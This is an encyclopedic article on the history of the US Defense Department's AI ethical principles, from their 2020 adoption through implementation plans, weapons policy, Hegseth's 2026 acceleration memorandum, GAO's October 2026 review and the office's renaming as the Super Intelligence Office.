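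In the final principle, DoD reversed the change that Hillis had won and returned to the draft's "disengage or deactivate". This alters little in practice, since neither version guarantees that a person will control the shutdown. The removal of "escalatory" may matter more. "Unintended behavior" covers escalation in principle, but nothing in the adopted text directs engineers to that danger in particular. The board had singled out escalation because it feared that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way out of a crisis. It suggested limits on the force a system could use, layers of authorisation, and something like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices move too far. Klare considered this principle especially important for preventing escalation in a nuclear crisis.

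### Criticism

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and had taken part in the board's expert sessions, told the Associated Press that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She objected to the word "appropriate", which she said was open to many interpretations. Jack Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war*.

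His reply justifies the word "appropriate", because a missile clearly needs a different amount of supervision from a maintenance tool, and both amounts will change. But it doesn't explain the cuts, because neither a promise to take responsibility for outcomes nor a warning about escalation would go out of date when the technology changed.

The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) also criticized the principles for giving little detail about how DoD would apply them on the battlefield. The five sentences set no deadlines or penalties, and they give nobody outside DoD a role in checking compliance. They also leave open whether a machine may ever decide to kill someone. The board had avoided that question too, and McQuade said this was because it was as interested in non-combat systems as in weapons.

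The board had answered some of this in advance. It wrote that it did not mean to "gloss over contentious issues" or to restrict what DoD could do, and that its principles rested on the law of war and on rules that already bound the military. It called DoD "a deeply ethical organization" and pointed to the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had sailed for more than 50 years without a reactor accident. Breaking Defense remarked that nobody had yet tested those ships by sinking them. The comparison is also weak because reactor engineers had established methods for showing that a design was safe, and the board itself said that such methods did not yet exist for some kinds of AI.

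Suchman's charge is hard to prove or dismiss on the text alone. DoD did want to win over technology companies, and Jack Shanahan said the principles were helping, although he thought some of the industry's "angst" was "a little hyped". But a department that only wanted good publicity had little reason to let more than 20 senior officers and officials criticize the draft in detail. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who had also taken part in the sessions, called adoption a good first step. She said the military still had to show that it could critically evaluate the data its systems used and deal with their cybersecurity risks. In *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, the think tank CSIS had similarly judged the board's version good overall and expected the difficulty to lie in carrying it out.

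## What became of the strategy and the principles, 2021 to 2026

The five principles did not specify how DoD would apply them. In May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Joe Biden, issued the first department-wide orders for applying them. Over the next two years, DoD wrote the principles into a plan and a weapons policy. In 2026, a new secretary gave them a much lower priority.

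### The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 plan

In Hicks's memorandum of 26 May 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and repeated the 2020 wording in full. Hicks added that they covered all of DoD's AI "of any scale", in combat and in office work, including autonomous systems. She called the programme Responsible AI and based it on six "foundational tenets":

- governance, meaning clear oversight of AI in each service and agency and across DoD;
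- the trust of troops, through training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users;
- tools and policies for managing risk while DoD develops and buys a system;
- requirements, so that the specifications for new systems include Responsible AI;
- cooperation with universities, companies and allies, and the promotion of international norms;
- a workforce with the right skills.

The principles describe how DoD's AI and personnel should behave, while the tenets describe how DoD should organise itself to achieve that. Hicks went beyond the 2020 principle of reliability, which calls for testing throughout a system's life, by also asking for monitoring in real time. She also wrote of "leading in military ethics and AI safety", a phrase from the AI Strategy.

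Hicks put the JAIC in charge and gave it a Responsible AI Working Council to coordinate the work. The council's members were to be colonels, navy captains and civilians of equal rank. The DIB had recommended a more senior body, a steering committee set up by the deputy secretary.

The council had 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. Hicks signed the plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months late. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned those lines to particular offices, according to GAO. Each service and agency was to name a Responsible AI lead. The leads had a year to report good examples, failures and ways to reduce risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022).

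DoD expected its Responsible AI programme to speed up its use of AI, because people are less hesitant to use a system they trust. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, said of technology and values that "we don't believe that we need to choose between them". The argument about trust is reasonable, but it depends on good tests and tools, because operators have no reason to trust a system just because it belongs to a Responsible AI programme.

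The CDAO, which took over from the JAIC, traced the programme back to Mattis's time. According to its *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), the programme began in 2018 with a mandate from Congress and a call in the National Defense Strategy for using "AI in a lawful and ethical manner to promote our values". The attribution to the National Defense Strategy seems to be a mistake, because the quoted words are in the public summary of the AI Strategy, in the passage that promised ethical principles.

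### Weapons policy and the political declaration

Hicks signed a revised Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. It kept the 2012 rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and the special senior review for some autonomous weapons. DoD also set up a working group to advise officials on the review, which had confused them during Mattis's term.

The main addition from the 2020 text was a requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles. This gave the principles firmer standing for weapons than for most other uses. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review, made a similar point about the 2021 tenets in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), saying that people at DoD understood them to be important but that they came in a memo, "so it's not a department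 instruction".

Three weeks after the directive, on 16 February 2023, the State Department presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a conference in The Hague. Much of it adapts the 2020 text for other governments. They are to minimise unintended bias, use auditable methods, give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration also takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09.

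The declaration is the closest the United States came to keeping the AI Strategy's 2018 promise to advocate global guidelines for military AI. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. But it is not legally binding, and China and Russia, the rivals of most concern in the AI Strategy, did not join.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

In late 2021 Biden's officials ordered a larger office to be set up under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The office combined the JAIC, DoD's chief data office, the Defense Digital Service (a unit of software specialists), Project Maven and the Advana data platform, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). DoD dissolved the JAIC in 2022. The JAIC had started out under the chief information officer, but the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary.

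The JAIC's shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, was supposed to give projects across DoD the common tools and data that the AI Strategy had called for. By January 2023, DoD had merged the platform's main parts into Advana. In September 2025, the CDAO confirmed to GAO that DoD had dropped the platform and that users had adopted other tools.

The AI Strategy lasted until November 2023, when the CDAO replaced both it and a 2020 data strategy with the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. The CDAO added a yearly review and promised performance indicators, neither of which the 2018 document had. Responsible AI remained part of the plan, and DoD expected better data to help with it.

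The CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when DoD placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Officials then had to rewrite the office's formal charter, which was only nine months old, and they were still rewriting it a year later.

### Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, secretary since January 2025, signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. His six-page memorandum set the goal of making DoD, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, an "'AI-first' warfighting force" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered seven projects, each with a single leader reporting monthly. One was to develop AI agents, programs that can do tasks on their own, to help with work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another was to give all three million military and civilian personnel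 access to leading commercial models.

Hegseth put speed first and wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for buying them. He wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Some of these procedures may well be needlessly slow, but the 2020 principles call for testing, and RAND had found in 2019 that DoD's methods were nowhere near good enough to ensure that AI was safe. A 30-day target leaves little time for better methods. The board also seems able to waive the principles themselves, since they are department policy and not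 law.

The Pentagon already aimed to adopt AI quickly before Hegseth. The 2018 AI Strategy called for quick projects and experiments in the field, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the 2023 strategy had also favoured rapid adoption of commercial models. But the earlier strategies treated safety and ethics as part of adopting AI well, while Hegseth treated some of that work as an obstacle.

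### "Any lawful use" and the new meaning of Responsible AI

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

AI companies commonly set rules on how customers may use their models, and some of these rules forbid uses that the law allows. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expected the new clause to create tension with such rules and with the safety limits built into commercial models. The firm suggested that some companies might need separate products for DoD.

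DoD has since fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over limits on how it can use the company's Claude models. It designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

Hegseth explained the new meaning of Responsible AI in a speech on 12 January, the day DoD released the memorandum. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that the days of "equitable AI" and other "social justice infusions" were over, and that Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's activities.

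This definition is much narrower than the 2020 principles. It keeps security and part of reliability, since it includes the truthfulness of models. It leaves out personal judgment and care, the need for personnel to understand their systems, and the ability to shut a system down.

Hegseth's attack on "equitable AI" also doesn't match what the word meant in DoD policy. DoD's "equitable" principle is to minimise unintended bias, and it doesn't mention diversity programmes. An image classifier that mistakes civilians for fighters because of gaps in its training data has this kind of bias. It would also fail Hegseth's own test, since he said DoD would judge models on whether they were "factually accurate".

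In both the memorandum and the speech, Hegseth credited Trump's first term with establishing America's lead in military AI. Maven, the JAIC and the AI Strategy date from that term, but so does the "equitable" principle that Hegseth was rejecting. Esper, Trump's second confirmed secretary of defense, adopted it in February 2020. Hegseth named neither Esper nor Mattis, and he offered no evidence for the lead. In May 2018, Mattis had warned Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China.

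### Whether the principles still apply

DoD does not appear to have rescinded the principles. Hegseth neither mentioned nor withdrew them in his memorandum. In its review of 14 October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". GAO also reported that Hegseth had demanded models without usage limits, so DoD now has two accounts of Responsible AI.

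Hegseth ordered the CDAO to make all existing AI guidance consistent with his memorandum, and officials could use that order to rewrite the principles or drop the "equitable" principle. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the office's branches planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy.

Defense One likewise said that Hegseth had not rescinded DoD's preference for "meaningful human control" of weapons, but warned that commanders might interpret the phrase differently or ignore it. DoD's own phrase, in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the concern applies to that wording too. A contractor that agrees to "any lawful use" has no say in how much judgment is appropriate.

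### GAO's October 2026 review

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO in 2024 to review how DoD was carrying out Responsible AI. GAO conducted the review from September 2024 to October 2026. CDAO officials told the auditors that DoD had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and that the real number was probably higher.

GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD about one AI project each. They were the five military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force), three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

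| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |

Ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common these problems are, as GAO cautioned. Some of the projects were at an early stage, Czyz told NPR. The six respondents who had identified risks were doing what the programme requires. The other four responses are harder to interpret, because their systems may be harmless or nobody may have looked closely. The clearest failure is that four projects lacked matching requirements, since Hicks had made requirements one of her six tenets.

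Bot Mutiny reported that two respondents described more specific problems. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. This makes it hard to follow the principle of traceability, which calls for data sources and methods that DoD can audit, and the problem will probably grow as DoD buys more commercial models.

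The Working Council that Hicks set up did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of DoD said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out how others had done it. Five years after its creation, the council still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

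The division that runs Responsible AI was also understaffed. DoD authorised ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. As of April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the plan, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

Hegseth's memorandum didn't cause most of this. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, and the survey ended five months before Hegseth signed the memorandum. By then, responsible AI had already become a low priority inside the CDAO. The memorandum makes a recovery less likely because it sets officials deadlines meant to increase speed, but none for finishing the 2022 plan.

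GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both in an email but had acted on neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. It did not answer when NPR asked about its plans. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older recommendations on AI.

### The Super Intelligence Office

DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had signed an executive order in September directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles. The order did not change existing AI regulations. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems more intelligent than people, but the new name does not imply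 that DoD has such systems.

Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth had appointed in January to run the office, said its programmes and contracts would continue without interruption. They include the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Work's 2017 project and that DoD now uses for command and control across the military.

The office became less open. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the office's new website named only Stanley and one deputy, whereas earlier versions had listed other officials. DoD's spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that its last known director, an Army colonel, had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former DoD official, said that industry, Congress and the troops who rely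 on these tools need to know who is accountable for them.
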